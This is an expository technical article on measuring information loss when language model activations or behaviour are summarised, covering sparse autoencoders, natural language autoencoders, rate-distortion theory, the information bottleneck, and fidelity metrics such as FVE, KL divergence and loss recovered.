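# Measuring what is lost when a model's behaviour or internal state is summarised

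## What can be lost when a model is summarised?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Most of the data it examines is too large for anyone to read. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still study, holds 768 numbers at each layer for each word or word fragment it processes, so a passage of 128 words or fragments produces 98,304 numbers at a single layer. Researchers therefore work with summaries, such as a score, a few labelled components or a paragraph of English. They also summarise a model's behaviour, condensing thousands of responses into a percentage or a written profile.

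Every stand-in of this sort is a summary, and it can be judged on its fidelity and its faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely a reconstruction from the summary matches the original, by some stated measure. Faithfulness is whether the summary's claims about the model are true. A summary can do well on one and badly on the other, and the literature does not always distinguish the two terms.

### From text to activations to probabilities

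A language model begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looking up a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network processes each token on its own. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer ℓ the state at a given token is

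h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ),

with a for the attention update and f for the feed-forward update. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a way of looking at the architecture that comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The vector that the stream holds at one layer and one token position is an activation.

Activations matter because the residual stream is the only channel through which a model's components communicate across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. A single activation is only part of the state, because attention heads in later layers also read the residual streams of earlier tokens. A detail lost from one activation may therefore still be present in neighbouring ones.

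After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary (GPT-2 has 50,257), which gives each token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the full computation and notes that multiplying the successive next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text.

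On this account, a model's behaviour is a map from prompts to probability distributions over outputs. A transcript is a single draw from one of those distributions, and a second draw may differ. The full map is too large to write down. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, allows more than 10^600 different prompts of 128 tokens. Any description of a model's behaviour therefore relies on a sample of prompts and answers, and is limited by which ones were sampled.

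### One activation, three summaries

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model finished with a line about a starving rabbit. The researchers then pushed a single vector, the activation at the line break, in a direction standing for "mouse" in place of "rabbit". The model changed its rhyme to match in roughly half of their attempts, so the vector evidently carries some information about a word that is still a whole line away.

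The shortest summary of this activation is a single number, such as the output of a probe. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict one property from activations. Suppose a probe trained to tell verse from prose multiplies the vector by its learned weights, adds up the results, and returns 0.97, which means "almost certainly verse".

A longer summary might consist of ten features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and each entry is a feature. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use, the encoder computes a strength for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

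z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Here x is the activation, z the list of strengths, x̂ the reconstruction, b a learned offset, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂. With k set to ten, the summary of the line break is ten dictionary positions and ten strengths. These features have no names, so a person or another language model has to look at passages in which a feature is active and propose a label such as "rhyming verse" or "rabbits". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this labelling as a separate, second step.

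The paragraph comes from a natural language autoencoder, which is a pair of language models. The first turns an activation into text, and the second turns the text back into an activation. For this line break, the first model wrote several sentences about a playful poem, probably heading for a joke about a rabbit. Its text also included a quoted line, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", that appears nowhere in the prompt.

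### Messages and the decoders that read them

All three summaries use an encoder, which produces a short message from the original, and a decoder, which turns the message back into something comparable with the original. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) describe an SAE as a way to send activations to a friend, who needs the code for each activation and the decoder network that converts codes into vectors. For GPT-2, they give the size of a raw activation as 5,376 bits and that of a typical SAE code, with 65 of 25,000 features active, as 1,405 bits. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) instead assume that the sender and receiver agreed on the network beforehand, so only the code counts towards the size of the message (the rate). They weigh this rate against the reconstruction error (the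 distortion).

Including the decoder in the count makes little difference over a large dataset, because the decoder is sent only once, while a code is sent for every activation. But leaving it out makes it easy to forget how much the summary depends on it. The ten features are useless without the dictionary, and the paragraph about the rabbit poem relies on a reader who already knows English and is familiar with jokes and poems.

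A decoder can be a formula, a network or a person, and one message can have several decoders. A formula decodes the number 0.97 into the average activation of verse passages, while a person who knows what the probe was for decodes it into the belief that the text is a poem. The dictionary decodes the ten features into a vector. A person who reads the features' labels gets a rough idea of the topic, which depends almost not at all on the features' exact strengths. When a summary describes behaviour, the message is a profile of the model, and the decoder is whoever uses the profile to predict the model's answer to a new prompt. *The Explanation Game* (2020) scores explanations of a classifier this way. An explainer passes a short message to a "layperson", in practice a simple model such as a linear classifier, and the score is the share of cases in which the layperson reproduces the original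 classifier's decision.

A measured loss therefore depends on both the message and the decoder. Two interpretability methods that read an intermediate activation as a next-token prediction illustrate this. The logit lens applies the model's own final matrix directly to the activation, skipping the remaining layers. The tuned lens applies a learned linear correction before the same matrix. Ferrando and colleagues report that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, which is why researchers began to train such corrections. The activation is the same in both cases, so a poor reading through the logit lens does not prove that the information was missing.

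Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the general treatment. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. By Shannon's measure of information, which ignores the cost of computation, the cipher text contains as much about the sender's plans as the plain text does. To a reader without the key it contains almost nothing. They therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use. Let H(Y) be the lowest average surprise (negative log-probability) that any member of V can achieve when guessing Y unaided, and H(Y|X) the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

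I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's quantity. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed, bell-shaped error, it is the share of variance explained multiplied by the total variance. Using variance explained, one of the field's most common fidelity scores, therefore assumes a reader limited to such predictors.

Xu and colleagues present decryption as a case where computation creates usable information. They say this violates the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message cannot increase its Shannon information about anything else. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes processing as adding no information and only making existing information easier to use, which seems the better description.

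### Comparing the original with its replacement

The simplest way to compare an activation with a decoder's reconstruction of it is to take the squared distance between the two vectors. This measure weights every direction equally, but some directions may affect the model's output more than others. Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction back into the running model and see how the output changes.

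Cross-entropy loss is the average surprise of the model at the token that really comes next in some text, so lower is better. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence ignores the text and compares two distributions with each other. For the original distribution P and the altered one Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log₂ [P(t)/Q(t)],

where the sum runs over all tokens t, and the result is zero only if the distributions are the same.

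The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Suppose that at the line break the original model gives "His" a probability of 50%, "The" 25% and "A" 25%, and that the rebuilt activation swaps the first two probabilities. The KL divergence is 0.25 bits. If the text continues with "His", the loss rises from 1 bit to 2. If it continues with "The", the loss falls from 2 bits to 1, and someone looking only at cross-entropy would conclude that the summary had improved the model. If the continuations are sampled from the original model, the average rise in loss equals the KL divergence exactly, but it may not if people wrote the text. Neither measure would show at this one token whether "rabbit" had been lost, because the rhyme comes at the end of the line, so the comparison has to cover the whole line.

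A score also needs a lower baseline, which is usually the model's performance after ablation, when an activation's content has been deleted. Zero ablation replaces the activation vector with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts, which keeps whatever all the prompts have in common. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero ablation can push a model into states that don't occur in ordinary use. The output then gets worse partly because the input to later layers is unusual, as well as because information is lost, so a reconstruction will look good by comparison.

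### Missing, unreadable and false

Some information never enters the message. The score of 0.97 does not encode the rabbit, and by the data processing inequality no decoder, however powerful, can recover what the encoder dropped. The decoder can only guess from what is usual for verse. A good guess will raise the fidelity score, even though the guessed detail does not come from this particular activation.

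Other information is in the message, but the reader cannot extract it. Mencattini and colleagues show that an SAE can have few active features and low error while its features are mixtures of several concepts. In one of their toy experiments, an SAE with three features had to represent four concepts. Each feature initially stood for nearly one concept, but training rotated the features into blends because blends gave a lower error. The dictionary can decode a blend, but a person who sees that the blend is active cannot tell which of its concepts was present. (Mencattini and colleagues call an SAE "faithful" when its reconstruction is accurate, which is a claim about fidelity.) Text summaries can have the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training objective does not require the text to be readable by humans, or even related in meaning to the activation, so the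 network that rebuilds the activation may use information in the text that a researcher reading it would miss.

A bad result alone does not show which of these has happened. On one classification test, the text that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% over training, and they could not say whether the relevant facts were absent from the activation, the test was noisy, or the facts were hard to put into words. Changing the reader helps narrow down the cause. If a probe finds the property in the activation but no reader finds it in the text, the text probably lacks it. If a more capable reader does find it in the text, the earlier reader missed it. However, a strong probe may learn the task from its training labels instead of revealing what the activation holds, so some researchers run it on randomised data as a control. A successful probe also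 shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it.

False information is a different kind of harm, because it can leave a reader worse off than having no summary at all. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, usable information is never negative on average, because the best available predictor can always ignore the summary. But it can be negative for a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes of the pointwise version of the measure. Suppose a reader gives a 1% chance that the prompt mentions a white jacket, and raises it to 90% after reading the summary. If the prompt mentions no jacket, the reader's surprise at the truth has risen from about 0.01 bits to 3.3 bits. The guarantee about averages also holds only for a reader who has learned how far to trust such summaries, and most readers have not.

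The white jacket is easy to catch by checking the prompt. When there are thousands of claims to check, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade text against a stated criterion. The judge can also make mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that one of their judges agreed with 186 hand gradings 97% of the time, and described another, which compared claims with the prompt, as generally reliable but sometimes wrong.

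Claims about the model's internal state have no such answer key. If a paragraph describes the text as being about dogs when the prompt is a baking recipe, the claim is false of the prompt, but the model might conceivably have represented dogs for some other reason. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* calls such a claim "implausible" rather than false.

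## How much can a summary of fixed length keep?

When a summary is short enough, some loss is unavoidable. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the mid-twentieth century, gives the minimum. The original X is a random draw from a known distribution, and the theory considers every possible encoder and decoder. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per original at which the average distortion can stay at or below D. As Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019) set out in *Rate Distortion For Model Compression*, Shannon's theorem equates it with

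R(D) = min I(X; X̂),

where the minimum runs over all ways of producing a reconstruction X̂ from X with an expected distortion of at most D. The quantity I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing the reconstruction reduces one's surprise at the original.

If X is a single number with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of variance σ², and the distortion is squared error, the function is

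R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

for D up to σ². Beyond that it is zero, because a decoder that receives nothing can achieve an error of σ² by always guessing the mean. Solving for D gives D = σ² · 2^(−2R), so each extra bit cuts the remaining error to a quarter.

Real activations are not Gaussian, so the formula is only a benchmark for them. A good code for real activations could beat it, because the Gaussian needs the most bits for a given squared error among distributions with the same variance. A code can also do worse, because the theorem gives the limit for encoding a long run of originals together, and encoding them one at a time generally falls short of that limit. For example, the best one-bit code for a single Gaussian number sends only whether the number is above or below the mean. This leaves 36% of the variance as error, compared with a theoretical limit of 25%.

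### Three directions and three bits

An encoder has to divide a summary's bits among an activation's many directions. For example, a simplified activation might have three independent Gaussian directions with variances 16, 4 and 1, and a summary of 3 bits. Each bit removes three quarters of the remaining error in the direction that receives it, so the next bit should always go where the remaining error is largest. The first bit therefore goes to the first direction and reduces its error from 16 to 4. The first and second directions now have equal errors, and giving each of them one of the remaining bits leaves an error of 1 in all three directions. In total, the first direction gets 2 bits, the second gets 1 and the third gets none.

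The total squared error is 3, compared with 21 for a decoder that always outputs the mean. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is one minus the ratio of these errors, or 1 − 3/21 = 0.857, which is the highest any 3-bit code can achieve.

Lecture notes from Linköping University derive the general rule, called reverse water-filling. The encoder chooses a level λ, leaves an error of exactly λ in every direction whose variance is above λ, and assigns no bits to the rest. Here λ is 1. If directions vary together, the encoder first rotates the data so that the new directions are uncorrelated, then divides the bits by the same rule, as TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* describes.

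Suppose the first two directions hold the genre and topic of a poem, and the third holds the word on which the model is about to rhyme. The 3-bit summary contains nothing about the rhyme, so the decoder fills in the same average value for the third direction in every poem. Nobody could tell from a score of 0.857 that the rhyme had been lost.

A researcher who cares about the rhyme might count errors in the third direction 16 times as heavily. The weighted errors then start at 16, 4 and 16. One bit each for the first and third directions brings all three to 4, and the best use of the last bit is to split it equally. (A third of a bit makes sense as an average over many activations.)

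| Direction | Variance | Bits, plain error | Squared error left | Bits, weighted error | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.52 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.52 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.16 |
| FVE | | | 0.857 | | 0.753 |

The FVE falls by a tenth because the first two directions are now less accurate. But the weighted error falls from 18 to about 7.6, so the summary serves its purpose better. Both codes are 3 bits long and each is the best possible by its own measure, so what a short summary loses depends on the distortion measure chosen.

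The weighting of errors can come from the model itself. Gao, Liu and colleagues compress a network's parameters instead of its activations, and define distortion as the change in the network's output. For small errors, this weights the error in each parameter by how strongly the output responds to that parameter. When they pruned and coarsened small image classifiers, the weighted measure gave a lower cross-entropy loss than plain squared error at every compression ratio they tried, and better accuracy in most cases. If distortion is measured as the change in a model's loss, they recommend squaring the change so that a compressed model with a lower loss than the original still counts as an inexact copy.

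### Choosing a target instead of a distance

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argue in *The information bottleneck method* that the main problem with rate-distortion theory is the need to specify a distortion function in advance. They write that "an arbitrary choice of the distortion function is in fact an arbitrary feature selection". In their example, a transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but it loses the voice, which matters to anyone who wants to identify the speaker.

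Their remedy is to name a second variable Y, the target, and keep whatever in X helps to predict it. Writing X̃ for the summary, the encoder minimises

I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y).

The first term is the rate, the second is the information that the summary keeps about the target, and β sets how many bits of rate a bit about the target is worth. When β is zero, every original gets the same summary. As β grows, the summaries become arbitrarily detailed. The solution measures distortion by the KL divergence between the target's distribution given the original and its distribution given the summary, although the formula itself contains no distortion function. Two activations can therefore share a summary if they lead to similar predictions about the target, even if they are far apart as vectors.

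If the target in the example above depends only on the third direction, the bottleneck uses all 3 bits to encode that direction. The summary's FVE is below 0.05, because the third direction holds only 1/21 of the variance, but no other 3-bit summary keeps more information about the target.

Someone still has to decide what the summary should keep, now by naming the target. If the target is the next token, the encoder may drop the rhyme, which affects a token several words later. The method also needs the joint distribution of X and Y, and Tishby and colleagues leave open how to obtain a good enough sample of it. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), the use of mutual information rested at first on intuition and was only later connected to a well-defined coding problem. In that problem, the distortion is the negative log of the probability the decoder assigned to the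 target's true value.

### The data-processing inequality and the limited reader

Whatever the target, a summary X̃ made from X alone satisfies

I(X̃; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

By the data-processing inequality, a summary made only from an activation cannot contain more information about the prompt than the activation does. If a language model also reads the prompt before describing the activation, its text can contain more, and the inequality then limits only what the text can contain about the prompt and activation together.

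The inequality also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Suppose that two numbers in an activation are each +1 or −1 at random, and the property of interest is whether their signs agree. The activation determines the answer, so by Shannon's measure it holds 1 bit about the property. But a logistic probe, whose predicted log-odds are a weighted sum of the two numbers, can do no better on average than if it ignored them. A one-word summary, "agree" or "disagree", keeps only one of the activation's two bits, but a probe can read the property directly from it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the same gap between the information a representation holds and what a probe can use can arise when the representation encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form.

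Xu and colleagues define usable information for a stated family of predictors, and it is easier to estimate than Shannon's mutual information. In high dimensions, one popular estimator of mutual information can never exceed the logarithm of its batch size, so it cannot return more than 10 bits with 1,024 examples in a batch. For usable information, Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from n samples shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n if the family is suitably simple. This guarantee weakens as the family grows, because a rich family can fit chance patterns in the sample, but a family that is too simple may miss the relationship altogether.

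Two readers may rank the same summaries differently, and the result also depends on the direction of prediction. Xu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Similarly, a model might easily predict a summary from an activation but fail to predict the activation from the summary.

Usable information is also not always comparable with Shannon information. *Data Checklist* describes the information usable by a bounded family of predictors as less than the Shannon amount. This holds when the reader's guess without a message is already as good as possible, as it is for an ordinary classifier of labels. It can fail for linear predictors that assume a fixed width of error, for which usable information is the variance explained. For example, an ideal one-bit code for the direction with variance 16 reduces the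 squared error to 4. The formula of Xu and colleagues then gives 12 natural units, or about 17 bits, of usable information from a one-bit message. Measuring the activation in different units would change this figure.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses the wider question of whether a deterministic transformation can create useful information. It proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a computationally limited observer can learn from data. Epiplexity excludes content that only looks random to such an observer, like the output of a pseudorandom number generator. However, it does not show whether a particular summary has kept the part that a researcher needs.

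### Training as lossy compression

An activation may itself be a lossy summary of the text before it. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) apply the information bottleneck to language model training, on the view that a model learns by keeping only what helps to predict the text to come. They estimated how much information the activations of OLMo2, a family of openly released models, held about the input and about the output to be predicted at successive points in training. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, information about the output rose first. The models then slowly lost information about the input and approached the limit set by the data-processing inequality. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the limit.

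Across 47 openly released models, performance on six benchmarks correlated with the ratio of output information to input information (0.52), but barely with output information alone (0.08). Performance correlated most strongly (0.76) with how much information the activations held about which of two answers people preferred. This suggests that which information a model keeps matters at least as much as how efficiently the model compresses it, although a correlation across finished models cannot show that better compression causes better performance.

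The measurements are also coarse. Conklin and colleagues scale each activation to unit length and compare its direction with a random set of reference directions. Two activations that point almost the same way therefore count as nearly identical, even if later layers respond to them differently. "Input" and "output" here mean single tokens or runs of up to four, not whole prompts. They say that they are not estimating the true entropy of the activations, only a quantity that allows comparisons on fixed data. The two-phase pattern has also been disputed. Earlier studies of small networks, which they cite, found that the compression phase can depend on the type of nonlinearity, and that networks can generalise without a compression phase.

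If the account is broadly right, some details of a prompt will be missing from an activation, or very hard to read there, because the model did not need them. It is not an error for a summary of the activation to omit such a detail.

### Counting features and counting bits

Researchers who train SAEs usually measure the size of a summary by its number of active features, written L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue for counting bits instead. They appeal to the principle of minimum description length (MDL): among explanations that are accurate enough, choose the one that takes the fewest bits to send. For every active feature the message has to identify the feature and state its strength, so its length is at most about

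L0 × (B + log₂ N),

where B is the number of bits for a strength and N is the number of features in the dictionary. With B at 7, a summary with 60 active features from a dictionary of 1,000 takes about 1,020 bits. A summary with 50 active features from a dictionary of a million takes about 1,350. The second looks smaller by the usual count and is in fact a third longer.

At the extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible passage, so that exactly one feature is active for each passage. For GPT-2 and passages of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this code takes 13,993 bits, about ten times the 1,405 bits of the ordinary SAE code. Their figure appears to be a mistake. Picking out one passage takes 1,999 bits, and they seem to have multiplied this by 7 where their formula adds 7, which would give about 2,006 bits. The SAE code is still shorter, but it explains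 only 93% of the variance, while the dictionary with one entry per passage loses nothing.

The corrected figure raises a problem for description length as a measure of explanation. The 1,999 bits are the passage itself, and a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 could use them to recompute all 128 activations at a given layer, which works out to under 16 bits per activation. Few people would accept the passage as an explanation of the activations, since the receiver has to run the model to get them. The SAE code is also not remarkably short for its accuracy. By the Gaussian formula, 768 independent directions of equal variance would need about 1,470 bits to reach an FVE of 0.93, and directions of unequal variance would need fewer, so ordinary compression might well match the SAE code.

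An SAE also lets a reader interpret its features one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues explicitly require this property, which they call independent additivity. It means that the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a reader would have to study how each feature changes the meaning of every other, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has more than 300 million pairs, too many for anyone to study.

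Under this requirement, fewer active features can mean more bits. Suppose that concepts A and B each occur in half of all activations, independently of each other. A dictionary with one feature for each concept has one active feature on average and needs 2 bits. A dictionary with separate features for "A only", "B only" and "both" has 0.75 active features on average, but coding the three features separately takes 2.43 bits. Training for sparsity alone favours the second dictionary, and so encourages feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over many narrow features. The separate feature for "both" does save bits if the concepts almost always occur together. For example, if each concept still occurs in half of all activations and both occur in 45%, the split dictionary needs about 1.57 bits.

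Nested concepts give a similar result. If half of all activations involve animals and half of those involve birds, separate features for "bird" and "other animal" need 1.62 bits per activation. Sending whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, whether "bird" is too needs 1.5 bits, although more features are active on average.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by training SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error and comparing their description lengths. Features looked like small fragments of digits in narrow dictionaries with many active features, and were close to whole memorised digits in wide dictionaries with few active features. An SAE between these extremes had the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes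 from one small image dataset and the authors' own interpretation of the features. The procedure also requires training many SAEs to choose one, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

*Evaluating Explanations* has since adopted the number of bits in an SAE's code as its measure of an explanation's conciseness. That count leaves out the verbal labels, which are what a person reads. Ayonrinde and colleagues also see a link with work on whole mechanisms, where a better understanding of the model permits a shorter proof about its performance.

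### The difficulty of finding a short explanation

Even with an agreed measure, the best short summary may be impractical to find. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, study explanations that consist of part of the input, such as the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. To test a set of pixels, they keep those pixels, fill in the others at random, and measure how much the classifier's score changes. The distortion is half the expected squared change, and the rate is the number of pixels in the set. They look for the smallest set whose distortion stays within a limit.

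Their hardness result concerns classifiers whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. A set of inputs is good enough if the classifier keeps its answer with probability at least δ when the inputs in the set are held fixed and the rest are chosen by fair coin flips. For any δ from ½ up to but not including 1, deciding whether a good enough set of a given size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be much harder than NP. The problem is hard because there are exponentially many sets to search, and checking each one means estimating a proportion over exponentially many ways of filling in the remaining inputs.

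An approximate answer is also hard to guarantee. Keeping all d inputs gives an explanation at most d times larger than the smallest one. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α), for any fixed α between 0 and 1. Their proof uses a classifier that outputs 1 if a logical formula is true or if every entry in a long separate list of inputs is 1. If some assignment makes the formula true, fixing a comparatively small set of inputs makes the output 1 almost certain. Otherwise, the explanation has to include about as many inputs as there are in the list. An algorithm with that guarantee could distinguish these cases and so solve satisfiability, which is NP-hard.

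This is a worst-case result about specially constructed circuits. Networks of moderate size can represent such circuits, but trained networks may not resemble them. The theorem also covers sets of inputs, not SAE features or paragraphs of text. Macdonald and colleagues also propose a heuristic that gives each pixel a relevance score between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to lower distortion and total relevance together. It outperformed established methods on two image datasets, particularly when the explanations were small, but it is not guaranteed to come near the minimum. If such a method returns a long explanation, the decision may have depended on many inputs, or the method may have missed a shorter explanation.

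## Which numbers score the reconstruction of an internal state, and what do they miss?

Rate-distortion theory does not specify a distortion measure. Researchers who work on activations mostly use one of half a dozen measures, which compare either the vectors or the model's outputs. Most of the evidence about how these measures behave comes from SAEs, but the formulas apply to any summary that a decoder can turn back into a vector, including a paragraph of text.

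### Comparing two vectors

The mean squared error is

MSE = E‖x − x̂‖²,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector and E for the average over many activations. It needs no baseline, but it is hard to interpret for the same reason. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which describes Google DeepMind's release of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, note that the length of raw activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. An error of 40 could be tiny at one layer and enormous at another.

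FVE, the score used in the three-direction example, removes the units by dividing by the error of always guessing the mean activation x̄:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖², FVE = 1 − FVU.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which some papers call normalised MSE, uses the dataset's mean as its baseline, so the score depends on the dataset. A summary that gives only the word "poem" or "code" explains some of the variance over a mixture of poems and computer code, but none over poems alone.

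Papers also differ in how they scale activations. Gao and colleagues and Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, scale every activation to length 1 before computing the error. Lieberum and colleagues instead divide all activations at a site by one fixed number during training. With a fixed divisor, an activation ten times as long as another can contribute a hundred times as much squared error, so a few very long activations can determine the score. Scaling every activation to length 1 gives each token a similar weight.

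Cosine similarity compares only directions:

cos(x, x̂) = x·x̂ / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 if the original state and its reconstruction point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It does not detect reconstructions that are too short, a common fault of early SAEs. The cause was a training penalty on the total strength of the active features. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect with a single feature of true strength 1. Training then minimises (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = ½, so the reconstruction has a perfect cosine similarity but half the correct length. To detect this, the paper computes the factor by which all of an SAE's reconstructions would have to be multiplied to minimise the squared error. A factor above 1 means that the reconstructions are too short.

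Cosine similarity also needs a baseline, although papers seldom give one. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1 at right angles to it. A decoder that outputs only the shared vector has a cosine similarity of 3/√10, or about 0.95, with every activation, but an FVE of zero.

### Comparing two runs of the model

Let CE(v) be the model's average cross-entropy loss when the vector v stands in for the activation. The increase in loss is

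ΔCE = CE(x̂) − CE(x).

Its baseline is the loss of the unmodified model, and its units are nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) per predicted token. Loss recovered divides this increase by the damage from ablation:

loss recovered = 1 − [CE(x̂) − CE(x)] / [CE(0) − CE(x)].

Here CE(0) is the loss under zero ablation, the baseline that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and a vector of zeros scores 0%.

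The third measure is the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions with x and with x̂ in place, averaged over many token positions. It needs no ablated model as a baseline. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers it to loss recovered. He describes a case where the original and altered models give the correct token the same probability, but all their other leading candidates differ. Loss recovered would then be perfect even though the reconstruction is poor.

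A commenter on Gurnee's post doubted that a summary should have to preserve so much, since changes among the wrong tokens might be noise that needs no explanation. Gurnee replied that KL divergence already gives little weight to tokens to which the original model assigned low probability. He agreed that the measure needs a good baseline to show how large a divergence could be due to noise.

### The same reconstruction at 96.7% and at 90%

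Take an invented model with a loss of 3.0. With reconstructions in place of its activations the loss is 3.3, and with zeros in their place it is 12.0. The loss recovered is

1 − (3.3 − 3.0)/(12.0 − 3.0) = 96.7%.

Suppose that replacing the activations with their mean gives a loss of 6.0. If the researcher uses this as the baseline, the score for the same reconstructions is

1 − (3.3 − 3.0)/(6.0 − 3.0) = 90%.

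The mean vector would score 66.7% on the first scale, although it contains no information about any particular activation. A loss-recovered figure is therefore close to meaningless without its baseline, and figures with different baselines cannot be compared.

Gao and colleagues likewise object that zero ablation is too easy a baseline. Their largest SAE, with 16 million features trained on GPT-4's activations, recovers 98.2% of the loss by this measure. They propose instead measuring how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the model running on the SAE's reconstructions. For GPT-4 with this SAE, this was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

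The two figures can describe one reconstruction because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose the loss of the invented model's family is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by only 11%, and a rise from 3.0 to 3.3 corresponds to keeping (3.0/3.3)²⁰, or about 15%, of the compute. The compute scale makes small increases in loss visible and has a meaning outside interpretability research. However, it requires a family of similar models with known losses at different compute budgets, and it is still based on average loss. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is probably somewhat worse at most things, while a model with reconstructed activations might be nearly as good as the original on most text and useless on one topic.

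Mean squared error (MSE) is not a reliable substitute for these measures of output. Gao and colleagues found a clean power-law relationship between MSE and both KL divergence and the increase in loss, but only when they held the number of active features fixed and varied the dictionary size. The relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active features after training. At equal MSE, their TopK SAEs also raised the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions.

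### The same FVE at different places in a model

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer of Gemma 2: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward network, and the residual stream. The FVU was roughly comparable across the sites, but the increase in loss was consistently higher for the residual stream.

They conjecture that a single attention or feed-forward output is usually such a small part of the stream that even a large error in it changes little for later layers. Suppose a feed-forward output has 1% of the stream's variance, and an SAE at either site leaves 20% of that site's variance unexplained. The error is then 0.2% of the stream's variance for the feed-forward output and 20% for the stream itself. The next layer therefore receives an error a hundred times larger in the second case, although the FVU is the same.

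Loss recovered could rank the sites in yet another order, because ablating the stream also does far more harm than ablating one layer's output. The increase in loss better shows how closely a model with reconstructions in it resembles the original, but it is a poor way to compare the quality of the SAEs themselves, since a bad SAE on an unimportant layer may hardly affect the loss.

Comparisons between models have a similar problem. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an individual researcher's log, reports that with a fixed number of active features, the variance explained can rise as the language model gets larger, even though the reconstructions preserve the model's behaviour less well. It attributes the rise to how activation variance changes with scale. The experiments are small, and the log explicitly does not claim a scaling law. A larger study has since traced a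 similar distortion to a specific cause.

### A direction with almost all the variance

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. These massive activations make attention heads attend more to those tokens, and their values can be largely independent of the input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies how they affect SAE scores. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layers of ten models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text, and repeated the training from different random starting points.

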